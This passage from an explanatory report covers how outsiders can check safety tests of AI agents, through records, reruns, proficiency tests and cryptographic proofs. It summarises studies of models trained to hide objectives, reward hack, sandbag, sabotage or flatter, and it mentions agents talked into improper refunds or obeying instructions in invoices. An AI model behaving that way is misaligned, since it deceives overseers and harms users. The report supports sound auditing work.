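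Deciding when to stop testing is harder. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, cited research in which human attackers got past every defence they faced, and asked how AIUC knows when it has done enough. Kvist answered that AIUC makes a judgement call, weighing the cost of more testing against the confidence that customers will pay for. A tester who stops after the first round that finds no failures will tend to stop on a lucky round, so the tester and seller should agree on the number of attempts and the pass mark before the round begins.

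## Checking a test from its records and by repeating it

A tester and a seller can agree on the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance, but this does little for the shop unless someone can check later whether the tester kept to the agreement. The tester therefore has to give a record of the test to the audit firm or to whoever checks the audit firm's work. A checker with a good record can find many faults without running the agent, but can find others only by repeating part of the test.

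### What the record should contain

| The tester hands over | The checker can then find |
|---|---|
| A dated plan: harms, number of attempts, pass mark, when to stop | A pass mark that moved, or a test that stopped after a lucky round |
| Versions of the agent and its model, the system prompt, tools and settings | A test of the wrong copy, or a product that has since changed |
| Every prompt and response | Old public attacks, or one attack reworded 100 times |
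| Every tool call and its result | A polite refusal followed by a refund, or a simulated payment tool that rejects everything |
| The grader's instructions and its verdict on each response | A lenient grader, or verdicts that someone changed by hand |
| Excluded and crashed runs, with reasons | Deleted failures, or timeouts counted as safe |
| Start and end times, staff hours and bills | Invented runs, or a week's work done in an afternoon |
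| Departures from the plan, with reasons | Results that the tester picked because they looked good |

The tester should file the plan with the scheme owner or another outsider before the first attempt, so that nobody can rewrite it afterwards. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, recommends this kind of pre-registration for AI evaluations in general. The idea comes from medicine, where most jurisdictions require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods in advance. The *PREP-Eval* protocol lets testers depart from the plan if they document and justify the change. Testers need that freedom in hostile testing, because a good attacker changes approach when the first attacks fail.

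The plan should also state what kind of user the tester is imitating. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes tests that represent typical users from those that represent specialists or malicious users.

Records of discarded runs matter as much as records of reported ones, because a tester can mislead by reporting only the best results. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time and the tester runs five rounds of 200 attempts. There is about a 37% chance that at least one round contains no more than one failure. The tester could then report that round alone and claim a failure rate of 0.5% or less, even though every transcript from it was genuine. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to record which settings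 they tried and which they discarded, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run.

The log has to cover the grader and the test environment as well as the conversation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls for it to include the grader's input, scoring rules and decision. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that could be found only in the environment's output. In a well-known test of harmful behaviour by agents, error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test, and researchers noticed this only later.

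### Published reporting rules

Several organisations have published rules for recording or reporting AI tests, but for different purposes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is for AI developers' public reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote its draft guidance, AI 800-2, for technical staff who run automated benchmarks, and opened it for comment in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

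| Rules | Kind of test | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Chemical and biological benchmarks | 28 reporting items, including the exact model version, checks on the grader and measures of uncertainty |
| NIST (AI 800-2 draft) | Automated benchmarks of models and agents | Good practice in choosing, running, analysing and reporting tests |
| International Network | Automated tests of models by outside evaluators | Full task and grader logs, versions, settings and discarded settings |
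| Carro and colleagues (PREP-Eval) | Any AI evaluation | A plan registered in advance, with departures from it explained |

STREAM is good at showing readers what a report leaves out. But it calls for only one example test item and response, so a report could satisfy all 28 STREAM items and an outsider still could not regrade the test. McCaslin and colleagues also state that it measures the quality of the reporting, not the test. The International Network's guidance, which builds on the NIST draft, comes closest to describing the record a checker needs.

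The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, has its own rules, called AEF-1. Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes them as a standard for independent evaluations, whereas STREAM is mainly for developers who report on their own models.

These rules only partly cover the refund agent's test. The International Network excludes hostile testing and tests of agents from its scope, but says many of its practices also suit agents. AIUC-1's documentation rule for outside tests requires much less than a full log. AIUC could close most of that gap by adopting the International Network's list and adding tool calls to it.

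### Reading, regrading and rerunning

The quickest check is to read a random sample of transcripts. At ten minutes each, 60 transcripts take one person about ten hours. The reader can see whether the attacks were any good, whether the agent understood them, and whether the grader's verdicts make sense.

Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from the airline part of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. They searched for tasks that nearly every agent failed, asked AI models whether the verdicts looked right, and then checked each task by hand. In nine of the faulty tasks, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading.

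When they removed those tasks, the average score across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The search started from tasks that agents failed, so removing the faulty ones was likely to raise scores anyway, which makes the count of errors the more useful finding. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to let a pushy customer talk it into breaking the policy, for instance by granting an improper refund, even though the two models, both now old, had similar overall scores.

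Random reading can miss rare problems, so Dubois and colleagues suggest also reading transcripts that look odd, such as those with tool errors, very short successful runs, or scores that vary widely between repeats. A program can also search every transcript. Tool calls have a fixed format, so a checker could list every refund the agent issued. Searches of ordinary language are less reliable. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" and missed those worded differently.

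If the tester deleted 50 failures before handing over the log, a checker who reads a sample of it won't find them. To detect the deletion, the checker has to compare the number of records with a source the tester doesn't control, such as the seller's server logs. The checker may also mistake an invented transcript for a real one.

Regrading costs more because the checker puts all 5,000 stored responses through a grader. Using the original grader and instructions should give almost the same number of failures as the report. If the report lists 100 failures and the same grader now finds 180, someone may have changed the verdicts. Using a different grader, or people, shows whether the original verdicts were right.

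Regrading uses the same stored responses, so it cannot show that the attacks were weak, that the tester attacked the wrong copy of the agent, or that someone made up the responses. A second AI grader may also make the same mistakes as the first, particularly if both use the same underlying model. The International Network advises evaluators to check AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

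Rerunning the prompts is the most demanding check because it needs the original system, working tools, dummy accounts and the seller's cooperation. It can expose invented results and faults in the original set-up, such as a blocked account that made the agent appear to resist every attack. But rerunning weak attacks doesn't make the test any stronger, and a seller who supplied a specially hardened agent the first time can supply it again.

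### How many records to check

Suppose that 5% of the records are fabricated and that a check always reveals whether a record is genuine. The chance that one random check finds nothing is 0.95, so the chance that 60 checks find at least one fabricated record is:

1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954

The chance of catching fabricated records by checking a random sample depends heavily on the share that are fabricated, and hardly at all on whether the log contains 5,000 records or 500,000. A dishonest tester may need to change only a few. To turn a true failure rate of 6% into a reported rate of 2%, the tester would have to alter 200 of 5,000 records, or 4%. Checking 60 records would catch that about 91% of the time. If the tester altered only the 20 most damaging records, the same number of checks would catch it just 21% of the time.

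| Share of records fabricated | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 4% | 91% | 74 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 21% | 748 |

Checking a record rarely shows for certain whether it is fabricated. If 5% of the records in a log are fabricated and the checker recognises only half of the fabrications they examine, checking 60 records has about a 78% chance of catching at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 119 checks. Matching each transcript to the seller's payment and server logs is much more conclusive than reading it, provided the seller isn't part of the deception. Tamper-proof records would make it even harder to fabricate a test run.

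The checker must also choose the records. A tester who picks the 60 "representative" transcripts can leave out all the fabricated ones.

### When a rerun gives a different rate

Because the agent's answers vary, the checker has to compare rates, not single responses. Suppose the tester reported 100 failures in 5,000 attempts, or 2%, and the checker reruns 400 randomly chosen prompts and gets 24 failures, or 6%. If the true rate was the same both times, the best estimate of it comes from combining the two runs:

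p = (100 + 24) / (5,000 + 400) = 2.3%

The standard error, which measures how far apart two such runs would typically be by luck, is:

√(0.023 × 0.977 × (1/5,000 + 1/400)) = 0.78 percentage points

The 4-point gap is therefore about 5.1 standard errors. Statisticians usually start to doubt that a gap is due to chance at about 2 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

The calculation works only if the checker draws individual prompts at random. If the 400 prompts were 100 rewordings of each of four attacks, with the correlation of 0.3 between outcomes assumed earlier, they would provide about as much information as 13 independent attempts. The z value would then fall below 1, and the gap could easily come from the choice of attacks.

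Even a z of 5.1 doesn't show that the tester cheated. The checker's grader may be stricter, or the tester may have counted timeouts as safe. The checker may also have used a higher temperature or forgotten to reset the orders between attempts. Running both sets of responses through one grader is the quickest way to rule out a difference in grading. The settings and excluded runs in the record help the checker test the other explanations.

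The product may also have changed, perhaps without the seller knowing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made some of Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The International Network also warns that two suppliers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one uses quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. As with the quarterly retests, running the prompts on both versions would help show whether the original test was wrong or the product had changed. A rate of 6% on the old version would suggest a problem with the original test, while 2% on the old version and 6% on the new one would suggest a change in the product.

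A small rerun that matches the reported failure rate is only weak evidence that the rate is correct. If the true rate were 3% instead of the reported 2%, 400 reruns would produce about 12 failures instead of the expected 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance (z = 1.3). The checker would need about 3,300 reruns for an 80% chance of detecting the error, which is most of the work of repeating the whole test.

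### Is it the agent that customers use?

A seller could pass every rerun and still sell customers a different agent from the one tested. One way to check for this is to ask the tested copy and the live agent the same questions and compare their answers statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a method for language models. Applied to the refund agent, it would work as follows:

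1. Send the same 25 prompts to each system ten times, which gives 250 answers from each.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character.
3. Find the average match within the tested copy's answers, within the live agent's answers, and between the two.
4. Calculate distance = (match within tested) + (match within live) − 2 × (match between).

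If the systems are identical, answers should match across systems about as well as within each one, and the distance will be close to zero. If the average match is 14 characters within each system but only 11 between them, the distance is 14 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the checker shuffles the 500 answers between the two groups, keeping each with its prompt, and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the checker concludes that the systems differ.

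A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' method had a median power of 77.4% against models that were quantised or watermarked (altered so that their text is recognisable later). It detected every swap between entirely different models except some within Meta's Llama family, where power was about 75%.

In summer 2024 they tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 served something measurably different from Meta's published versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

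*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power to detect quantised versions of smaller models was below 20% and usually close to 5%, which is no better than the false alarm rate. It also found large distances between unmodified copies of the same model running on different software, so a seller could fail the test without having done anything wrong.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method that allows for legitimate differences in how a service runs a model. The checker runs the claimed model locally and scores how unlikely each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Legitimate choices, such as a different temperature, tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers that still score as very unlikely and compares the count with a threshold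 set from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The researchers tested whether 200 requests could reveal a provider that secretly sent 10% of them to another model. The method's power, or chance of detecting the substitution, was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. Versions of two older methods, including Gao and colleagues', had no power under the same conditions. But in one setting with ordinary user requests, the new method never detected the substitution when 10% of requests went to the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests.

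*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights (the numbers that define it), so an outside checker can't use it if the refund agent runs on a closed model such as Claude or GPT. Gao and colleagues' method needs only answers, but the tested copy may not exist later, so the tester should collect 250 answers to harmless questions on the day of the test and keep them in the record. The checker should collect the live agent's answers through an ordinary customer account that the seller can't recognise as the checker's.

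None of these methods compares the whole agent. Two copies could write identical text even though only one has the $500 cap in its payment code. The checker still has to compare the tools, limits and configuration, and try a $501 refund on both.

### Cost, confidentiality and weekly changes

Some of this checking takes little work, though sellers and testers can object that all of it together is too expensive. Reading 60 transcripts takes about a day and a half, and rerunning 400 prompts is 8% of the original work. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs. The International Network acknowledges that what evaluators with little money should prioritise is still an open question. A reasonable order would be to keep the full record of every test, read a sample each time, and rerun prompts at random or when the reading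 turns up something strange. A small start-up might find even that burdensome, but keeping no record saves very little, because text is cheap to store.

Confidentiality is a better objection, because the record contains attacks that still work, the seller's system prompt and perhaps customers' data. Publishing the attacks would help thieves and let other sellers prepare for the test. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave dangerous details out of the public report but give them to an independent third party, whose statement then appears in the report. Canada's AI Safety Institute takes a similar approach, which its British counterpart, UK AISI, summarises as "selective disclosure". Under this approach, evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive datasets and insights into attacks.

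Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Testing with dummy accounts keeps real customers' data out of the log. These arrangements let a checker check the test, but the shop still sees only the checker's conclusion and has to trust one more organisation.

Some agents change every week, so the tested version may be gone by the time a checker arrives. The checker can still read and regrade the stored responses. The seller can keep a frozen copy of the agent for reruns, but the copy won't work if the supplier has withdrawn the underlying model. In that case the checker has to come within days of the test.

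A properly checked result can still go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings include the assumptions they rest on and lapse automatically when those no longer hold, with automated monitoring to catch fast changes. A method from Chauvin and colleagues could do part of this monitoring. It looks for prompts on which a model at its lowest temperature is almost evenly split between two first words, because a tiny change to the model can shift it towards one of them. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 services and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as earlier methods with the same access. Where a supplier also reveals the probability of each word, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of further training.

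Such an alarm shows that the model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. If every small edit cancelled the certificate, sellers who update their products often could never keep one. The seller could instead rerun a few hundred stored prompts after each alarm and pay for a new test if the failure rate rose. A rise from 2% to 6% would stand out, but a rise from 2% to 3% probably wouldn't. Because several small rises could add up to a large one, the checker should compare each rerun with the original test, not just with the previous rerun.

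## Testing the testers with known answers

Rerunning a test can show that two testers disagree, but not which one is right. To find that out, someone has to give them a system whose faults are already known. Chemistry laboratories have used similar proficiency tests for decades.

### How laboratories are scored

An organiser prepares a batch of material, such as water containing a little lead, and sends a sample to every laboratory. The laboratories measure the lead by their usual methods and report by a deadline. They can't correct a result afterwards, because a copying error would mislead a customer just as a bad measurement would. The organiser then reveals the assigned value, its best estimate of the right answer. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) suggests running two to ten of these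 rounds a year.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17043, applies to the organisers. Accredited organisers had to move to its 2023 edition by May 2026, according to IAS (2025), an American accreditation body.

The organiser turns each result into a z-score:

z = (reported result − assigned value) / allowed standard deviation

The allowed standard deviation reflects how much error users of the result can tolerate. It does not depend on how widely the laboratories' results vary, so if all the laboratories do badly, they can all get bad scores.

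Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network of analytical laboratories, gives the usual limits. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score beyond 3 in either direction calls for action. A laboratory whose errors just match the allowed standard deviation will score beyond 2 about one time in 20, so a single warning means little. It will score beyond 3 only about three times in 1,000.

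Suppose an organiser sends the refund agent to several testers, with an assigned failure rate of 12% and an allowed standard deviation of 2 percentage points. One tester reports 5%:

z = (5 − 12) / 2 = −3.5

This tester missed more than half of the failures and needs to find out why. A tester who reported 19% would score +3.5, which is equally bad under this system. But a shop would probably lose more money by relying on the first tester.

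The number of attempts also affects the score. A competent tester who makes 100 attempts on this agent will score beyond 2 about one time in six by luck. With 2,000 attempts, luck would rarely move the result by more than 1.5 points.

A z-score of −3.5 doesn't show what the tester did wrong, but the organiser could find out by testing each skill separately. It could check the tester's grading by sending stored conversations that experts have already graded. It could check how the tester runs a test by supplying the prompts as well as the agent. The tester's skill at writing attacks needs a different exercise, because the correct failure rate depends on which attacks are used.

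### Finding the right answer for an AI agent

A chemist can add a weighed amount of lead to pure water and know the answer in advance. Nobody can weigh out a failure rate in the same way, but Thompson and colleagues list several ways to set an assigned value, and most could be adapted:

| Method | How it might work for the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make the item to a recipe | Program the agent to grant a random 12% of one kind of improper request | The agent's own failures come on top |
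| Use a reference laboratory | Have one very capable tester examine the agent at length | That tester's mistakes become the right answer |
| Use a consensus of experts | Have several strong testers agree on a rate beforehand | It is expensive, and they may share a blind spot |
| Use a consensus of participants | Take the middle of all the reported results | The best attacker may get the worst score |

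The last weakness could be severe. If nine testers used the old attacks from CAISI's study, which worked 11% of the time, and a tenth wrote the new attacks, which worked 81% of the time, the consensus would be about 11%. With an allowed standard deviation of 2 points, the tenth tester, who did the best work, would get a z-score of 35.

Chemists have a similar problem when the method partly determines the result. Thompson and colleagues say the organiser should then normally base the assigned value on one clearly defined procedure and tell participants which one. For the refund agent, this means fixing the prompts, the number of attempts and the definition of a failure. The 12% would then describe the agent's response to those prompts, and a thief with better ones might succeed far more often.

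If the assigned value is itself uncertain, the organiser should allow for that. Eurachem recommends a modified score, z′, when the standard uncertainty of the assigned value is more than 0.3 times the allowed standard deviation. Suppose the 12% has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points:

z′ = (5 − 12) / √(2² + 1.5²) = −2.8

The tester who reported 5% now gets a warning instead of a call for action.

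The agent must also stay the same throughout the round. Chemists check that their samples are uniform and don't decay. An organiser of AI exercises would need a frozen copy of the agent, preferably built on a model that the organiser hosts, because an outside supplier might update the model before all the testers had finished.

### Planting flaws

An organiser who wants to test attack-writing can plant flaws in the agent and count how many each tester finds. For example, the organiser could make the refund agent obey instructions in invoices, or remove the check that stops it from refunding an order twice. The organiser knows these flaws exist even if nobody can say how often customers would trigger them. The organiser could test auditors the same way, by leaving out an approval record or setting a limit only in the system prompt.

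A few planted flaws give only a rough measure of a tester's skill. A tester who finds seven out of ten has a catch rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, so a tester who finds five of the same ten may be just as good.

The organiser also needs to include clean systems, or at least count false alarms. Otherwise, a tester could get full marks by reporting every fault they could think of.

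### The hidden-objective experiment and AuditBench

The closest experiments used language models rather than commercial agents. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers intended. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

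Four teams and one planted flaw can't establish how good auditors are in general, and the same people can't try again because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes getting around this by having AI agents play the same game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early theory. When another program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

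Anthropic found that access to interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and to a search tool for the model's training data was key to winning this game. A tester who can only chat with a product has neither. However, Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new game.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of models for the same purpose. They trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or secretly favouring one country's interests, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B.

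The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the AI auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model continue raw text | About 35% |
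| The same tool, with a second AI model writing varied prompts for it | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Better access did not always improve results. The raw-text tool hardly helped until a second model wrote the prompts, partly because the auditor did not use it in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available. The "honesty" tool made some models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

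On models that were trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, the five tools that used a model's internals raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. A scheme that gives testers access to a model's internals should therefore check that they can use that access.

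The way the researchers planted the flaws mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. With a pass mark of 40%, the same auditor would therefore have passed or failed depending on how the organiser had made the models. All 56 models had a planted flaw, so the experiment couldn't show how often the auditor would wrongly report a flaw in a clean one.

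Two other studies did include clean models, and their results differed widely. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors at the UK AI Security Institute correctly classified only one of five models and wrongly suspected all three clean ones. After they received more access, they classified two of the five correctly. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI auditor found all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two benign ones. But those saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, and a tester's record on obvious flaws may reveal little about how they would do on hidden ones.

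### The safety institutes' joint tests

Government AI safety institutes have come closest to comparing laboratories. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's.

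The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gaps to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they set on the length of its reasoning. After correction, Singapore's figure was 96.2%.

The institutes did not calculate z-scores, but doing so could have helped. If the American result had been the assigned value, with an allowed standard deviation of 2 points, Singapore's z-score would have been −3.25 before the correction and −0.1 after it. A score below −3 would have been a good reason to look for a bug.

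On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, and their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The American institute, which got the highest score, gave more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. None of the institutes had made a mistake, so an organiser would have to specify the prompting before it could fairly call any score wrong.

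A second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity skills (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone, and the other institutes graded the results in their own languages, so this part compared graders more than laboratories. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the human graders.

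In the cybersecurity part, the institutes changed one setting at a time:

- Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes.
- A higher temperature hurt one of the two models but not the other. The report's analysis and its closing advice disagree about which one.
- Faults in the test environment may have lowered the scores. Signs of such faults appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts on one benchmark and 40% of the other's. On one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

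A tester who didn't read the logs would have blamed the agents for that last error.

The most recent joint test is closer to a real comparison of laboratories. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report that the Singaporean and Korean institutes agreed on 12 everyday tasks, including handling refund requests, and then built their test environments separately to see whether the environment affected the findings. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

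The two institutes also had to decide how to score cases in which a danger never arose. For example, an agent that fails to send an email can't leak anything in it. The institutes marked such cases "not applicable", left them out of the safety score and reported how often they occurred. Two testers who handled these cases differently could report different safety scores for identical behaviour.

These exercises had no assigned value, so they could show that institutes got different results but not whose result was closest to the truth. The institutes also helped one another during them, which is a sensible way to improve methods but gives little idea of how any institute would do alone. UK AISI says the network will focus particularly on agents in its next round of guidance.

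### Trying harder, artificial flaws and leaks

As with witness audits, testers may try harder when they know they are being examined. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories feel pressure to excel in proficiency tests and say that organisers mostly can't detect or prevent this.

The best remedy is a blind sample, which reaches the laboratory through an ordinary customer. For AI, the organiser could ask a real seller to submit an agent with planted flaws for normal certification. The seller would need believable paperwork and a working product, the organiser would have to pay the usual fee, and somebody would have to cancel any resulting certificate. A cheaper method is to slip 50 conversations with known verdicts into a tester's ordinary grading work, though this checks only the grading.

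Detecting even a large difference between a tester's exam work and ordinary work takes many planted flaws. Suppose a tester catches 90% of the flaws in an announced exercise and 60% in blind samples. An organiser would need about 32 flaws of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An organiser who sent the tester one blind agent a year, with five flaws in each, would need more than six years to reach 32, so it would make more sense to pool results across testers and look for a general pattern.

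Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model to have one specific behaviour changes only a small part of it, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. An organiser could instead use real flaws that sellers have already fixed. For example, if the maker of the refund agent once fixed a bug that allowed double refunds, the organiser could use the earlier version. These flaws are natural, but the selection is still biased towards flaws that people can find.

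Testers may also find real flaws that the organiser didn't know about. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models kept some quirks from the original Llama model, which made scoring harder. An organiser should investigate unexpected findings before counting them as false alarms, or it will penalise testers for being thorough.

Finally, answers can leak because testers talk to one another, move between firms and may use AI models trained on published test items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping questions or answers private for this reason. Sheshadri and colleagues published their models and training data, which helps with practice and research but makes the models unsuitable for a secret test. Thompson and colleagues recommend sometimes sending out more than one material in a round, so that laboratories can't simply compare answers,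 and never reusing a material in a recognisable form.

An organiser of AI exercises could similarly draw each tester's flaws at random from a large private collection. Some testers would get harder flaws than others, so the organiser would have to estimate each flaw's difficulty from earlier rounds. It would also have to retire flaws as they became known, which would make the exercise expensive to keep running.

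### Do AI certification schemes require this?

Chemistry laboratories generally have to take part in proficiency tests to become accredited. It is unclear whether any AI certification scheme requires its testers to do anything similar. Sensiba's account of joining AIUC-1 doesn't mention any exercise with known answers, though it is about an audit firm, not AIUC's own testers.

AIUC could write participation in proficiency tests into its agreements with audit firms, and organise those tests itself, without waiting for a regulator. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17043:2023*, a summary of the standard, lists contracts as well as regulations among the possible reasons for taking part. To test its own testers, AIUC would need an outside organiser to choose the flaws and keep the answers secret from AIUC.

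## Proof by hardware and cryptography that a test was run

A proficiency test shows what a tester can do, but not whether they made up transcripts on an ordinary job. Researchers have therefore tried to use special processors or cryptographic proofs to create records that a tester can't fake.

### The claim

For the refund agent, the claim might be that this version of the agent, given these 5,000 prompts and judged by this grading program, failed 2% of the time. If M is the agent, x₁ to xₙ are the prompts, and G is a grader that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is:

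R = [G(x₁, M(x₁)) + … + G(xₙ, M(xₙ))] / n

A proof has to specify exactly which M, prompts and G were used, and show that someone did the calculation. It also has to account for randomness in the agent's answers, because a tester who controls the random numbers behind them could rerun each prompt until the agent behaved well. The tester should get those numbers from someone else or fix them before the test.

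### Commitments and signed logs

The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A tester can publish the hash of a test plan before the first attempt, which commits the tester to the plan without revealing it. If the plan set a pass mark of 1% and the tester later changes it to 3%, anyone who hashes the edited plan will see that the result doesn't match the published hash.

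The tester should add a long random number to the plan before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who knew the tester's usual template could hash a copy with each likely pass mark and see which one matched.

The hash also needs a date that the tester can't alter. The tester signs the hash with a private key, and an outsider adds the time and signs the result. Anyone can check both signatures with the matching public keys. For AIUC-1, the outsider couldn't be AIUC, because AIUC runs the tests itself.

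Hashes can protect the log as well as the plan. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, and the tester can send the latest hash to the outsider every few minutes. A tester who later deleted a failure would have to recalculate every hash after it, and the new hashes would not match the ones the outsider holds.

The tester can also combine the hashes of all 5,000 transcripts in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the tester prove that a transcript was in the original log by showing it with only 13 other hashes. The checker can wait until the tester publishes the final hash before choosing 60 transcripts to read, so the tester can't replace the suspicious ones.

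All of this costs almost nothing, but it only prevents changes to an entry after the tester has made it. A tester could still type in an invented response during the test, and the log would preserve it. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* also points out that an ordinary log shows that a request was made, but not which model's weights answered it. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models, this logging is off by default.

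### A test inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run AI tests inside one. The refund agent's model would go through these steps:

1. The enclave starts a program that both sides have already inspected, and the hardware measures the program by hashing it.
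2. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement and the public key, using a secret key that nobody can extract. This is remote attestation.
3. The model's owner and the tester check the signature and compare the measurement with the program they inspected. If it matches, the owner encrypts the model for the enclave, and the tester does the same with the prompts and the grading program.
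4. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything it received.
5. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the grading program can tamper with the rest.
6. The hardware signs a statement that ties those hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

A tester who swapped in a lenient grader would get a valid signature, but the statement would contain the wrong hash. Anyone who knew the agreed grader's hash would notice.

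Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had little memory and no access to a graphics processor (GPU), so the researchers used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compressed it to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with those from a less compressed copy on a GPU. The enclave copy answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, and the GPU copy 58.9%. The enclave copy produced toxic text in 2.4% of cases and the GPU copy in 2.6%, a difference of one response in 500.

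By the paper's own prices, running the prototype in its enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for a GPU. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, but that figure compares an ordinary processor with a GPU and leaves out the enclave. If each of the refund agent's 5,000 attempts used 500 tokens, the enclave would take about 16 days and cost $145, while the GPU would take under four hours and cost $3. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using GPUs with built-in enclaves could cost as little as five times the normal price.

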